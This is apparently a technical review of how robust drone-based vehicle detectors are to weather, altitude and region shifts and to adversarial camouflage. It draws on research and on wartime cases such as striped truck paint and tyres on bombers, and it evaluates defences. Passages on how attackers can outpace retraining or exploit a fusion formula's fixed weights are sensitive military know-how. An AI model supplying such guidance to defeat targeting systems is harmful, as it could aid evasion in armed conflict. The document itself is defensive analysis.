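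Unoptimised patterns have had widely different effects in earlier experiments. In digital tests, random patches severely impaired detection when Woo and Lee placed them on car roofs, but hardly affected YOLOv5x when Lian and colleagues placed them on aircraft. Stripes over a whole truck could have an effect anywhere in that range. The effect will also vary with distance, because from high enough, neighbouring stripes blur together and the truck looks paler.

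UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that people still fly the battlefield drones remotely, and the paint's bright stripes could make a truck easier for a person to notice. The paint would then matter mainly where software finds the target or keeps the drone locked on to it. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, adds in its extract from the France 24 report that the effect depends on how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras. A hot engine may still stand out if the paint does not reduce the heat the thermal camera records.

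### Tyres on bombers

From autumn 2023, Russia laid car tyres on the wings and bodies of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at its Engels-2 air base. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, an early report, describes the method as cheap and improvised, with unknown effectiveness. The tyres might give some physical protection against small drones. They might also confuse missiles that compare an infrared image of the target with stored pictures. These missiles use a different technique from trained detectors.

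In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings (transcript in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*). Moore was explaining why models need frequent updates and did not mention Russia in that passage, so The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reads too much into the remark when it treats it as official confirmation of Russia's purpose. The remark does support the claim that tyres can disrupt detection, but Moore gave no figures.

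The War Zone also shows outlines of bombers painted on the tarmac at Engels-2. The outlines are meant to cause false positives, while the tyres, if they are meant for detectors, are meant to cause misses. A test that counts only misses would not measure the effect of the outlines, although they could draw a weapon away from a real aircraft.

### Who gains from retraining

The defender responds to new paint by photographing it, labeling the images and retraining the detector. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Humphreys estimates that this takes thousands of images, after which the other side can change the pattern and restart the cycle. The lab reports that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and Ukrainian forces keep adapting.

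The result depends largely on which side is faster. Suppose recall is 0.80 for trucks in familiar paint and 0.30 for trucks in new paint, and the whole fleet changes its pattern at once. The table gives average recall over time.

| Time to notice, retrain and deploy | New pattern every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 30 days | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
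| 180 days | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If retraining a model takes longer than the attacker takes to change the pattern, each update arrives too late to help. In the CSIS discussion, Moore describes a team that spends six months teaching a model to handle tyres on wings, only for the adversary to put something else there the next day. The moderator, Gregory Allen, cites a colleague's view that Russian tactics change every week.

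Collecting the images may take longer than the training. A detector that misses striped trucks will not save pictures of them, so people or another sensor must find them first. If each sighting gives 20 usable frames, 3,000 images require 150 sightings, and the frames from one sighting will look very similar. Painting every truck differently would make collection harder, because the defender would have few images of any single pattern.

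Central Command responded by letting the people who use the models update them. Moore describes a planned trial in which five groups of users would work with models from five suppliers, without help from the developers, and grade how easy the tools were to use. If analysts can label a new pattern on the day they first see it, they don't have to wait for a distant development team.

White paint is cheap, but repainting a large fleet takes labour and keeps trucks off the road, so the attacker will have old and new patterns in use together. A defender who keeps the old images in the training set also prevents earlier patterns from working again. Once the detector has learned the stripes, they may even help it, since few civilian trucks have them.

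Retraining works against paint because the image still contains a recognisable truck. Thick fog removes the detail that makes the truck recognisable, and training on foggy images helped little in the heaviest fog that Levy Birkental and colleagues tested. A driver who waits for such fog can use the same method after every update to the detector, so the defender will need another sensor or a road checkpoint.

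## Whether robustness to natural change brings robustness to attack

A team that has trained its detector on fog and snow may hope that it is now also harder to fool. The evidence gives this hope only limited support, and discussions of it often run together three separate questions:

- Does a natural shift bring the detector closer to an error, so that an attacker has less to do?
- Does the same shift weaken the attack itself, for example by blurring a pattern on a roof?
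- Does training for natural shift help against attacks, or training against attacks help with natural shift?

A natural change such as haze can help an attack by pushing a car's score towards the detection threshold, but it can also weaken the attack by washing out the adversarial patch on the car's roof. Most of the research is on classifiers, so its figures do not carry over directly to detectors.

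### How errors in noise put an attack within reach

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under random noise and errors under attack have a common cause. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value, and the error set is the region of that space containing all the images that a classifier gets wrong. Noise moves an image a long way in a random direction, and the error rate is the chance that the image lands in the error set. An attacker looks for the point in the error set nearest to the original image.

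If the boundary of the error set is flat, the error rate determines the distance:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.
2. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. Its standard deviation is also σ, however many values the image has.
3. If the boundary is at distance d, the noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.
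4. Solve for d:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and noise with σ = 0.1 gives an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23, away. The noise has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39, roughly 170 times that distance. Spread evenly over the image, an attack that reaches the nearest error changes each value by 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 255, while the noise typically changes it by about 25.

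The distance to the nearest error grows only slowly as accuracy in noise improves. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million would increase that distance from 0.23 to 0.48.

Real classifiers have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distance well for most test images. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made a classifier label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246 from the image, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the error rate for a single label can badly understate how vulnerable the classifier is to attack. The link between robustness to noise and robustness to attack also did not hold for one classifier of handwritten digits, which resisted small attacks but was no better in noise.

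The formula assumes independent noise in every pixel, but fog changes neighbouring pixels together, so a tester cannot use an error rate measured in fog. The formula also assumes that an attacker can change the whole image slightly, whereas a patch covers only a small part of it. If all pixels mattered equally, a patch of 40 × 28 pixels would have to change each value by about 7 grey levels instead of 0.15. Printed patches need much larger changes because one pattern has to work in many images.

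**A detector with many boxes.** For a detector, the formula becomes a limit on the distance, and the direction of the limit depends on the kind of error:

- **Misses.** An attacker has to push every box on a car below the threshold, and the nearest miss is at most as far away as the formula gives. Suppose a car has four boxes whose scores respond independently to noise, and all four fail together in 1% of noisy images. Each box then fails in 32% of them, so each boundary is close, and the nearest miss is at 0.10 instead of 0.23.
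- **False alarms.** One wrong box among thousands is enough, and the nearest false alarm is at least as far away as the formula gives. If 8,400 boxes contribute equally to a 1% chance of a false alarm, each boundary is about 0.47 away.

Boxes on the same car depend on nearly the same pixels, so the true distance for a miss probably lies between 0.10 and 0.23. Both figures are based on a flat decision boundary for each box, an assumption that may not hold in a detector.

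### Less margin on shifted images

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 706 classifiers trained to resist attacks did so on ordinary and shifted test images. The shifts included new photographs of the same classes and 15 synthetic corruptions. For classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, accuracy under attack was on average 18 percentage points lower on the shifted images. It was 30 points lower with synthetic fog and 32 points lower with changed contrast.

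The table shows two of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, one from the top of the ranking and one from much lower down.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, shifted (%) | Accuracy under attack, ordinary (%) | Accuracy under attack, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, large version | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| FBF | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 |

Part of the loss is ordinary error, because the classifier mislabels some images even without an attack. But of the images that BDM labels correctly before the attack, about 76% are still labeled correctly after it on ordinary data, and only 58% on shifted data. This is good evidence that shift narrows the margin for the images that remain correct.

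Li and colleagues point out that the most robust classifiers lose the most on shifted data. This is true in points, with BDM losing 26 and FBF 18, but BDM keeps a slightly larger share of its original score, 63% against 58%. Classifiers generally rank similarly on ordinary and shifted data, with some sharp exceptions. When images contained Gaussian noise, HAT's accuracy under attack fell by 46 points, compared with an average of 9.

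*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) found that attacks on adversarially trained classifiers were up to four times as successful when they started from images unlike the training data as when they started from familiar images. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that a shift which preserves the meaning of images can drastically change a classifier's robustness to attack, even after retraining on the shifted data. A team that retrains a detector for winter should therefore repeat its attack tests as well as its accuracy tests.

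In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for overhead detectors. They tested a YOLOv3 detector, trained on other aerial images of cars, on the side-street images from the 2021 patch experiment by Du and colleagues. Its average confidence in the cars was 0.83 in ordinary images and 0.63 after software added random weather, so the average margin above the 0.5 detection threshold shrank from 0.33 to 0.13. A patch of random colours then lowered the average confidence to 0.47, below the threshold. In bad weather, covering part of the roof with an unoptimised patch may be enough to hide some cars.

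The test set has only 63 images of one street, and confidence varied widely from car to car. The result supports the idea that the margin is narrower, but the size of the effect will differ elsewhere.

### When the shift weakens the patch

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, an optimised patch removed a smaller share of mAP in bad weather. Wang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern for two of their three detectors. The third, ARMOR, is a version they trained specifically to resist patches. A "defence-aware" patch is one the attacker optimised against the detector under test.

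| Detector | Patch | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, synthetic weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on the street | none | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Not trained on the street | defence-aware | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Trained on the street, with weather | defence-aware | 0.14 | about 0.35 |
| ARMOR | none | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| ARMOR | defence-aware | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The patch left the detector not trained on the street with 17% of its confidence in ordinary images and 37% in bad weather, so cars with a patch scored higher in bad weather than in good. ARMOR's scores fell in bad weather with or without a patch. This is probably because the patch did much less damage to ARMOR, so weakening the patch could not make up for the weather's harm to the image of the car.

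An attacker with a strong patch might therefore do better in clear weather against the first two detectors, but in bad weather against ARMOR. The first two detectors' average confidence stayed below 0.5 in both conditions, so neither would reliably find the car.

Wang and colleagues also tested printed patches on car roofs, with and without motion blur. A patch made for the detector that had no training on the street was less effective against that detector in the blurred images, where its confidence was 0.11, than in the sharp ones, where it was 0.01. Against the detector trained on the street, the same patch was more effective in the blurred images, with confidence at 0.23 compared with 0.38 in the sharp ones. The two sets of images must differ in more than blur, because the first detector scored cars without patches higher in the blurred set (0.92) than in the sharp one (0.83).

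The evidence that weather makes patches less effective is weak because both digital studies rely on the same street and similar weather software. The evidence is stronger for changes of scale, since a slightly smaller patch failed in RAND's digital check. A drone that flies higher or lower than the attacker expected may therefore defeat a patch, though flying higher also makes the car harder to find.

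### What training for noise or attack does in fog

Ford and colleagues compared training classifiers on images with added Gaussian noise to adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Both methods made the classifiers more resistant to noise and to small attacks, and each worked best on the problem it was designed for.

Adversarial training and training with noise both lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy under the strongest contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, training with noise raised accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered it in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

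*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Classifiers use both, and some ImageNet models reached over 50% accuracy using only high-frequency detail that people can hardly see.

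Relative to the strength of each frequency in natural images, random noise disturbs high frequencies much more than low ones. Training with noise or attacks therefore teaches a model to ignore fine detail and rely on low frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter those low frequencies, so the model loses accuracy on images with either. When Yin and colleagues added noise only at the lowest frequencies, an ordinary classifier made less than half as many errors as either the one trained with noise or the one trained with attacks. Those two models did far better than the ordinary one when the noise was at high frequencies.

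This is a reason to test any adversarially trained overhead detector in haze before using it. A model that ignores fine detail might also miss small vehicles, whose outlines are mostly fine detail. Both concerns are inferences from results on classifiers of ordinary photographs.

The frequency account does not fully explain robustness to fog. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier with random noise that had the same average strength at each frequency as synthetic fog. If frequency alone mattered, this training should have raised accuracy in fog. Instead, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest, probably because fog reduces the contrast of whatever is in the scene, while noise adds a pattern unrelated to it. A team preparing for fog should train on real or simulated images of fog instead of noise with similar statistics.

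A defence that removes fine detail does not stop every patch either. The penalty on jagged patterns leaves optimised patches with little high-frequency content. Wang and colleagues found that SHIELD, a defence based on JPEG compression, worked well against random coloured noise on a roof but gave almost no protection against an optimised patch.

### Reliance on the background

Adversarial training can also make a model depend more on an object's surroundings. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) distinguish core features, which belong to the object, such as a boat's hull, from spurious features, which only tend to occur with it, such as the water around the boat.

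Suppose an attacker can change an image only by a limited total amount. If a boat detector relies only on the hull, the attacker can concentrate the whole change there. If it also relies on the water, the attacker has to divide the change between the two, so the detector is harder to attack. But it is also more likely to miss a boat on a trailer. Moayeri and colleagues prove a version of this trade-off for a simple linear model. The result depends on how the attack is limited. If the limit applies separately to each feature, the attacker can disturb the water without disturbing the hull any less, and the effect appears only when the spurious features (here, the water) are larger in scale than the core ones (the hull).

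They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. On images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, these models lost about the same share of their accuracy as ordinary models. They lost a larger share than ordinary models on ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. In another test, the team replaced each image's background with one from an image of a different class. An ordinary classifier's accuracy was 9.7% lower than when the new background came from the same class, and the accuracy of one adversarially trained model was 18.9% lower.

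The two studies do not conflict, because the average over corruptions can hide the losses in fog and contrast that Ford and colleagues measured. Together they are strong evidence that adversarial training can reduce a classifier's robustness to some natural shifts. An overhead detector that learns to rely on the tarmac around cars could similarly lose accuracy when vehicles drive across fields, but neither study tested detectors.

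*Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) also makes a theoretical case for a benefit. It proves that a model robust to small input changes also performs well on data close to its training distribution, but the proof does not cover distant distributions. Light haze might be close enough, but a move from nadir to oblique views probably is not.

### What weather training does against a patch

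Wang and colleagues tested whether training an overhead detector on synthetic weather also makes it more robust to attack. They trained YOLOv3 on 780 images of the side street, with and without the weather, and then attacked it. The "transfer" patch was made to attack the detector as it was before this training.

| Training images | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, transfer patch | Confidence, defence-aware patch | AP, defence-aware patch |
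|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street only | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Street with synthetic weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |

Weather training hardly improved confidence scores against an attacker who knew the detector, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it does not improve adversarial robustness. But it removed most of the attack's effect on AP. The two measures give different results because, after weather training, the cars had very low scores but still ranked above almost everything else in the image.

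The result is promising, but it comes from a single small test. An operator with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would still miss most of the attacked cars. A much lower threshold might recover them on this street, but it would risk false detections in a scene with more objects that resemble cars. The experiment also used ten altered copies of each image, so some of the gain may come from the larger training set rather than the weather.

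### Whether the same detectors do well on both

A buyer may want to know whether the detector that performs best in bad weather is also the hardest to attack. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, by Mei, Lian and colleagues, compares 20 detectors for aerial images on both. The natural tests add seven effects to DOTA images: rain, snow, fog and four kinds of random noise. The attacks use four kinds of patch, each optimised against the detector under test. The table lists the five best detectors in some of the tests.

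| Test | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Swin Transformer | Cascade R-CNN | FoveaBox |
| Fog | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | Swin Transformer | SSD | FoveaBox |
| Gaussian noise | YOLOv5 | YOLOv3 | VFNet | FoveaBox | TOOD |
| Patch on the target (AP-PA) | Cascade R-CNN | FreeAnchor | YOLOv5 | Swin Transformer | YOLOv3 |
| Patch beside the target (AP-PA) | Faster R-CNN | FreeAnchor | Cascade R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet |
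| Background pattern (CBA) | VFNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | ATSS | Swin Transformer |

YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 took the first two places under all seven natural effects, but neither came first under any attack. Faster R-CNN did not make the top five under any natural effect, but it came first or second under two of the attacks.

Mei and colleagues report no correlation between robustness to natural change and robustness to attack, but their full rankings allow a rough check. Counting all versions of YOLOv5 as one, there are 16 kinds of detector, so two random lists of five would share 1.6 names on average. The lists for noise and weather share an average of 2.8 names with the lists for patches on the target and 1.1 with the lists for patterns around it. Detectors that rank well in noise and weather may therefore have some advantage against patches on the target, but the lists show no advantage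 against patterns around it.

Even this comparison is uneven, because the natural ranking uses mAP, which favours detectors that were accurate to begin with. The top three detectors in fog are also the top three on clean images. The digital attack scores remove that advantage by measuring each detector against its own clean result. Vinaykumar and Kamasani add that the benchmark uses generic effects, not physical models of particular conditions. Their own detectors coped with rain but failed in low light, so natural robustness is not a single property either.

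*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) is a larger comparison on everyday photographs. It tests 61 detectors under 25 synthetic corruptions and under attacks that slightly alter the whole image. Detectors with higher clean accuracy also did better under corruption, but performance under corruption did not correlate with performance under attack. The main measure was each detector's score on its worst corruption, which was very low for all of them because of fog and some kinds of motion blur. Scores so close together make a correlation hard to detect, but the benchmark reports the same findings with average scores, which makes this less of a concern.

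Among models with ordinary training, robustness to natural change should correlate only weakly with robustness to attack. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data, notes that such models have almost no resistance to small attacks, however accurate they are. Ranking models by their weather scores therefore cannot replace testing them against attacks.

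## Training and design choices for shift and attack together

A team that hardens a detector against one threat also has to test it against the other. Researchers have seldom done this for overhead detectors. Most training methods for bad weather or new regions have no published attack test, and most patch defences have no test in fog or from the air. Some methods need more photographs, while others need a second sensor or examples of the attack.

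### Real images and altered copies

Training on labelled images from the difficult condition is the most direct remedy for natural shift. In the HazyDet tests, adding 400 images of real fog to the synthetic training data raised the VFNet detector's score in real fog by 10 points.

Training on local images alone does not protect a detector against adversarial patches. Wang and colleagues' detector was at least as easy to fool with a patch made for it after training on images from the test street.

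Adding synthetic weather to existing images is cheaper than flying in fog to collect new ones, but it can reduce accuracy in clear air, as the fog tests with a ground camera showed. In the street test, adding synthetic weather helped the detector rank patched cars above false alarms but hardly raised its confidence in those cars.

### Generated training images

An image generator can supply training images of a place or viewpoint that the labelled data do not cover. Fang and colleagues used one to move a car detector to Utah from New Zealand, and from the mixed locations in DOTA. Their method needs boxes or centre points for cars in the original region, but only a yes or no for each Utah image, depending on whether it contains a vehicle:

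1. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, on photographs of both regions, with a different prompt for each.
2. Generate images of both regions and save the generator's cross-attention maps, which show the parts of an image most closely linked to a word such as "car".
3. Train an ordinary detector on the real labelled images and use it to label the generated images of the original region.
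4. Train a second detector to find those cars in the attention maps. The maps hold little colour or texture, so they should differ less between regions than the images do.
5. Use the second detector to label the generated images of Utah, and train the final detector on them.

The table gives AP50 on real images of Utah.

| Detector | New Zealand images only (%) | With generated Utah images (%) | DOTA images only (%) | With generated Utah images (%) |
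|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1 | 69.3 | 52.5 | 75.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 57.6 | 68.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| ViTDet | 55.7 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 67.1 |

All eight scores rose. The yes-or-no labels still take work because the Utah training set has 2.1 million crops, each covering 14 by 14 m. Someone who looks at a crop and sees a car could click on it with little extra effort, but the main comparison includes no detector trained on such clicks. It also gives no scores for the original region after the change, so any drop in performance there is unknown. Cars parked close together are also a weakness because their attention maps overlap.

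Zhou and colleagues compared their method, which turns photographs into short videos, with two other generators. The scores are mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Added images | VisDrone (%) | Semantic Drone, 200 training images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 51.8 |
| ControlAug (same layout, new appearance) | 30.5 | 50.1 |
| InstaGen (new images from text) | 29.8 | 55.3 |
| Video frames | 31.2 | 57.7 |

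ControlAug lowered the score on the smaller dataset, so generated images can hurt performance. On VisDrone, videos with moving objects helped about as much as videos with a moving camera (31.3% and 31.1%). When a scene is photographed from steeply above, a simulated camera circling it can pass through the ground and produce impossible views.

The gains shrink as the amount of real data grows. In a related test that scored object outlines in everyday photographs, the gain fell from 3.5 points with 5,000 images to 2.0 with 20,000. The faster video model takes about 18 seconds per clip, so generating five clips for each of VisDrone's 6,471 training images would take one graphics processor almost a week. The tracking model that carries boxes from frame to frame also sometimes loses very small objects in dense aerial scenes. The generated frame then shows a car without a box, and the detector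 learns to treat that car as background.

Neither team tested its detectors against attack. *Synthetic Data for Object Detection* (Fang, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, pairs the Utah work with a study that uses an image generator to attack detectors. The generator repaints a vehicle to match its immediate surroundings or something common in the scene, such as the trees around a car park. A second stage adjusts the result to lower a detector's scores. For a physical test on aerial scenes, Fang projected the camouflage onto 3D-printed model cars. The two projects are separate in the thesis. Training a detector on the camouflaged images and testing it in a new region would show whether generated data can help with both shift and attack.

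### Training features to ignore the conditions

A detector trained on images from many altitudes can still learn features that work at only one of them. Domain-adversarial training discourages this by penalising features that reveal the altitude, angle or weather of an image. "Adversarial" here refers to two parts of the network being trained against each other, not to an attacker.

In their 2019 method, Nuisance Disentangled Feature Transform (NDFT), Wu and colleagues added three small networks to Faster R-CNN, one each to predict altitude, viewing angle and weather. Training repeats these steps:

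1. The early layers turn a batch of images into features, which go to the detection layers and to the three predictors.
2. With the predictors frozen, the early layers and detection layers change to reduce L = L_det + Σ γᵢ Σ p ln p. L_det is the detection error, p runs over a predictor's probabilities, and γᵢ is the weight on that factor.
3. If any predictor is right on 90% of the batch or less, the predictors train on the true labels until all of them pass 90%.
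4. Every 1,000 rounds, the predictors restart from random weights and learn again from the current features.

The quantity Σ p ln p is the negative entropy, which is lowest when a predictor is most uncertain. For three altitude bands, the negative entropy is −1.10 if the predictor gives each band a probability of one third, and −0.11 if it gives one band 98% and the others 1% each. Maximizing the predictor's classification error instead would be less stable, because that error has no upper limit and its gradients can explode.

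Steps 3 and 4 keep the predictors strong enough to train the early layers. A weak predictor would be uncertain even if the features still revealed the altitude, so the early layers would learn nothing from it. The 90% rule also implies that the features probably retain some altitude information, unless the predictors memorise each batch. The detector does not use the predictors after training, so it runs as fast as before.

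The table shows AP on UAVDT at an IoU threshold of 0.7, first for ordinary training and then for training with the penalty on one factor or on all three.

| Test images | Ordinary (%) | Altitude (%) | Angle (%) | Weather (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low flights | 68.1 | 66.4 | 71.1 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Medium flights | 49.7 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 51.6 | 56.2 |
| High flights | 18.7 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 16.1 | 20.6 |
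| Front view | 53.3 | 53.9 | 57.5 | 62.4 | 64.9 |
| Side view | 68.0 | 67.4 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 67.5 |
| View from above | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 24.0 | 28.8 |
| Day | 45.6 | 47.3 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| Night | 52.1 | 45.8 | 56.7 | 59.7 | 64.2 |
| All images | 45.6 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 47.9 |

With all three factors, AP rose by 2.3 points overall and did not fall in daytime conditions. The gains were mostly in conditions that were already easier. AP rose by 11.5 points for front views and 12.0 at night, but by less than 2 points for high flights and views from above.

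Wu and colleagues conclude that removing more factors gives better results, but in their table, removing angle and weather together reached 46.0%, less than removing either alone. They don't report how much results vary between training runs, so differences of half a point may be due to chance.

On VisDrone, with a stronger detector, NDFT raised mAP from 48.4% to 52.8% at the best penalty weight and helped at all six weights tested. Each of these tests applied all three penalties, so they do not show which factor mattered. Wu and colleagues also took features learned on UAVDT and retrained only the last layer on VisDrone. Vehicle AP was 79.5% with NDFT and 75.3% without it. The same detector trained entirely on VisDrone reached 76.8%, which makes the transfer result the best evidence that NDFT helps on unfamiliar data.

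### When removing altitude hurts

Penalising altitude alone lowered AP on high flights by 2.0 to 4.1 points at all four weights that Wu and colleagues tried. The full method, NDFT, may not help on high flights either. In a second table, which compares NDFT with a different use of the same labels, its AP on high flights is 16.1%, below the 18.7% of ordinary training.

A likely reason is that the detector can use altitude to estimate how large a car should be. At 15 pixels, a car and a rooftop air-conditioning unit can look alike, and knowing the scale helps to tell them apart. Features that don't encode scale lose this information. If the drone logs its altitude reliably, rescaling the image uses the same information.

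The penalty can also remove information about objects from the features if those objects are more common at some altitudes. Suppose half the training images come from low flights, and people appear in 90% of those but in only 10% of the high ones. A predictor could then guess the altitude correctly 90% of the time just from whether an image contains people. To prevent this, the penalty would have to remove the evidence of people from the features. A team should therefore balance the objects across altitudes before training, or at least check recall for each class at each altitude afterwards.

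Some later methods give the detector more information about the conditions. Angelidis and colleagues recommend a separate branch for each viewing angle, and PCDF uses condition labels to guide how it mixes colour and infrared. Other methods still hide which domain an image comes from, but the two domains are now the labelled images and unlabelled images from the place where the detector will be used.

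### Adapting to unlabelled images

An operator usually has plenty of unlabelled footage from the new conditions. In a teacher-student method, one copy of the detector (the teacher) labels this footage, and another (the student) trains on the teacher's highest-confidence boxes.

*Teaching in adverse scenes*, a 2025 paper, applies this to drone images in haze. Its method, SF-TMAT, has four parts:

1. A detector learns from labelled clear images.
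2. Software hides part of the features from each hazy image, and the student learns to fill in the gaps. The hidden share grows while training goes well and shrinks when the error rises.
3. The teacher labels the hazy images. A separate confidence threshold for each class decides which boxes the student learns from.
4. Partway through, the student's early layers return to their weights from the first stage, which helps it to escape poor solutions.

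The threshold in the third part moves towards 0.5√m − 0.2v, where m is the mean confidence for the class and v its variance. For a class with m = 0.49 and v = 0.04, the target is 0.34. Rare classes such as buses have low average confidence, so they get a lower threshold and keep more of their boxes. The variance of scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so it lowers the target by at most 0.05.

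On HazyDet's synthetic haze, the detector trained only on clear images reached an AP50 of 34.6%, and training with the teacher raised this to 66.9%. Most of this gain did not depend on the teacher, since training without it reached 59.5%. SFA, an earlier method that uses domain-adversarial training, reached 65.8%.

The paper also reports that SF-TMAT beat detectors trained with labels on hazy images, including Faster R-CNN at 48.7%. This comparison may mix two scoring conventions. Feng and colleagues report the same 48.7% as plain mAP. If they averaged over stricter IoU thresholds, as COCO does, the comparable score for SF-TMAT is 38.1%.

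Real fog was much harder. SF-TMAT scored 37.7% on the real images, and four rival methods scored between 35.5% and 37.3%. The paper gives no score on these images for the detector trained only on clear images, so the gain in real fog is unknown. HazyDet also pairs each synthetic hazy image with its clear original, so the labelled and unlabelled images can show the same scenes. An operator in a new place would not have this advantage. The method did badly in very low flights, which were rare in its training data, and in one snowy example all the detectors missed the buses.

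Adaptation can also make a detector worse. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, Faster R-CNN scored 53.1% in Utah after training only on New Zealand. Three methods that adapted it with unlabelled Utah images scored 49.2%, 36.2% and 29.0%. The same family of methods helped with haze, possibly because haze changes only the appearance of a scene, while a new region also changes its layout. A team should label at least a small test set from the new place before it replaces the old detector.

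SF-TMAT has not been tested against attacks, and its design suggests a risk. If the teacher misses a truck in new camouflage, the student trains on an image that treats the truck as background. Repeated training on such images could teach the detector to ignore trucks in that camouflage, so people should check a sample of the unlabelled images for objects the teacher missed.

### A second sensor, weighted by weather

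A second sensor can supply information that the colour image lacks. Adding infrared raised mAP on DroneVehicle from 47.9% to 62.5%. An attacker might also have to fool both sensors, although a single pattern or material may affect both.

In 2023, Chen and Chu, in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, proposed combining a colour camera, an infrared camera and synthetic-aperture radar, which sends out its own microwaves and works at night and through cloud. The combined score is a weighted average of the three detection probabilities, and a person checks any target that scores at least 45%. The weights depend on the temperature T (0 to 25 °C), a rain level R (0 to 40) and a cloud level C (0 to 10):

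- colour: (3 − 0.02R − 0.1C) / S
- infrared: (3 + 0.04T − 0.02R − 0.1C) / S
- radar: 3 / S

S is the sum of the three numerators, so the weights add up to 1. On a clear day at 25 °C, colour gets 30%, infrared 40% and radar 30%. In the heaviest rain and cloud at 0 °C, colour and infrared get 22% each and radar gets 56%.

In ten simulated trials, the three sensors combined found the target nine times, radar alone eight times, infrared six and colour five. The detection probabilities were random numbers from a set range, adjusted for weather, and no detector processed an image. Averaging alone can explain the result. If three sensors each draw a number evenly between 40% and 60%, one sensor passes a 45% threshold in 75% of trials, and the average of the three passes in 93%. With a 55% threshold, the average would do worse than a single sensor, passing in 7% of trials against 25%. Every trial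 contained a target, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

The fixed weights create two problems in a storm:

- **Blind cameras.** If neither camera can see through the cloud and both report 0%, a radar detection at 80% gives a combined score of 44%. The system would discard a target that radar had found.
- **A known weak point.** If an attacker suppresses the radar return completely, the other two sensors can contribute at most 44% even when both are certain. Chen and Chu note that a change of material or surface texture can disturb radar recognition.

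An attacker who knows the formula can work out the weights from a weather forecast, choose weather in which one sensor dominates, and prepare for that sensor alone. The infrared weight is also flawed because it rises with air temperature, while an infrared camera depends on the temperature difference between a vehicle and the ground.

Sending a target to a person whenever any one sensor produces a high-confidence detection would be harder to exploit, because the attacker would have to defeat all three sensors. It would also produce more false alarms. If each sensor independently produces a false alarm at 2% of locations, at least one of the three will produce one at 5.9% of locations.

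### Adversarial training and a cheaper substitute

The usual goal of adversarial training is

min_θ E[max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its true boxes and δ for the attacker's change. The inner step finds the change that raises the error L most, and the outer step adjusts the model to resist it.

An attack on a detector can suppress a box, move it or change its class. The survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024) describes MTD, a method that trains on more than one source of attack for this reason. The survey also reports that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. One response is to separate the learning signals from clean and attacked images. Another method saves computing time by using a single change to attack every object in an image at once.

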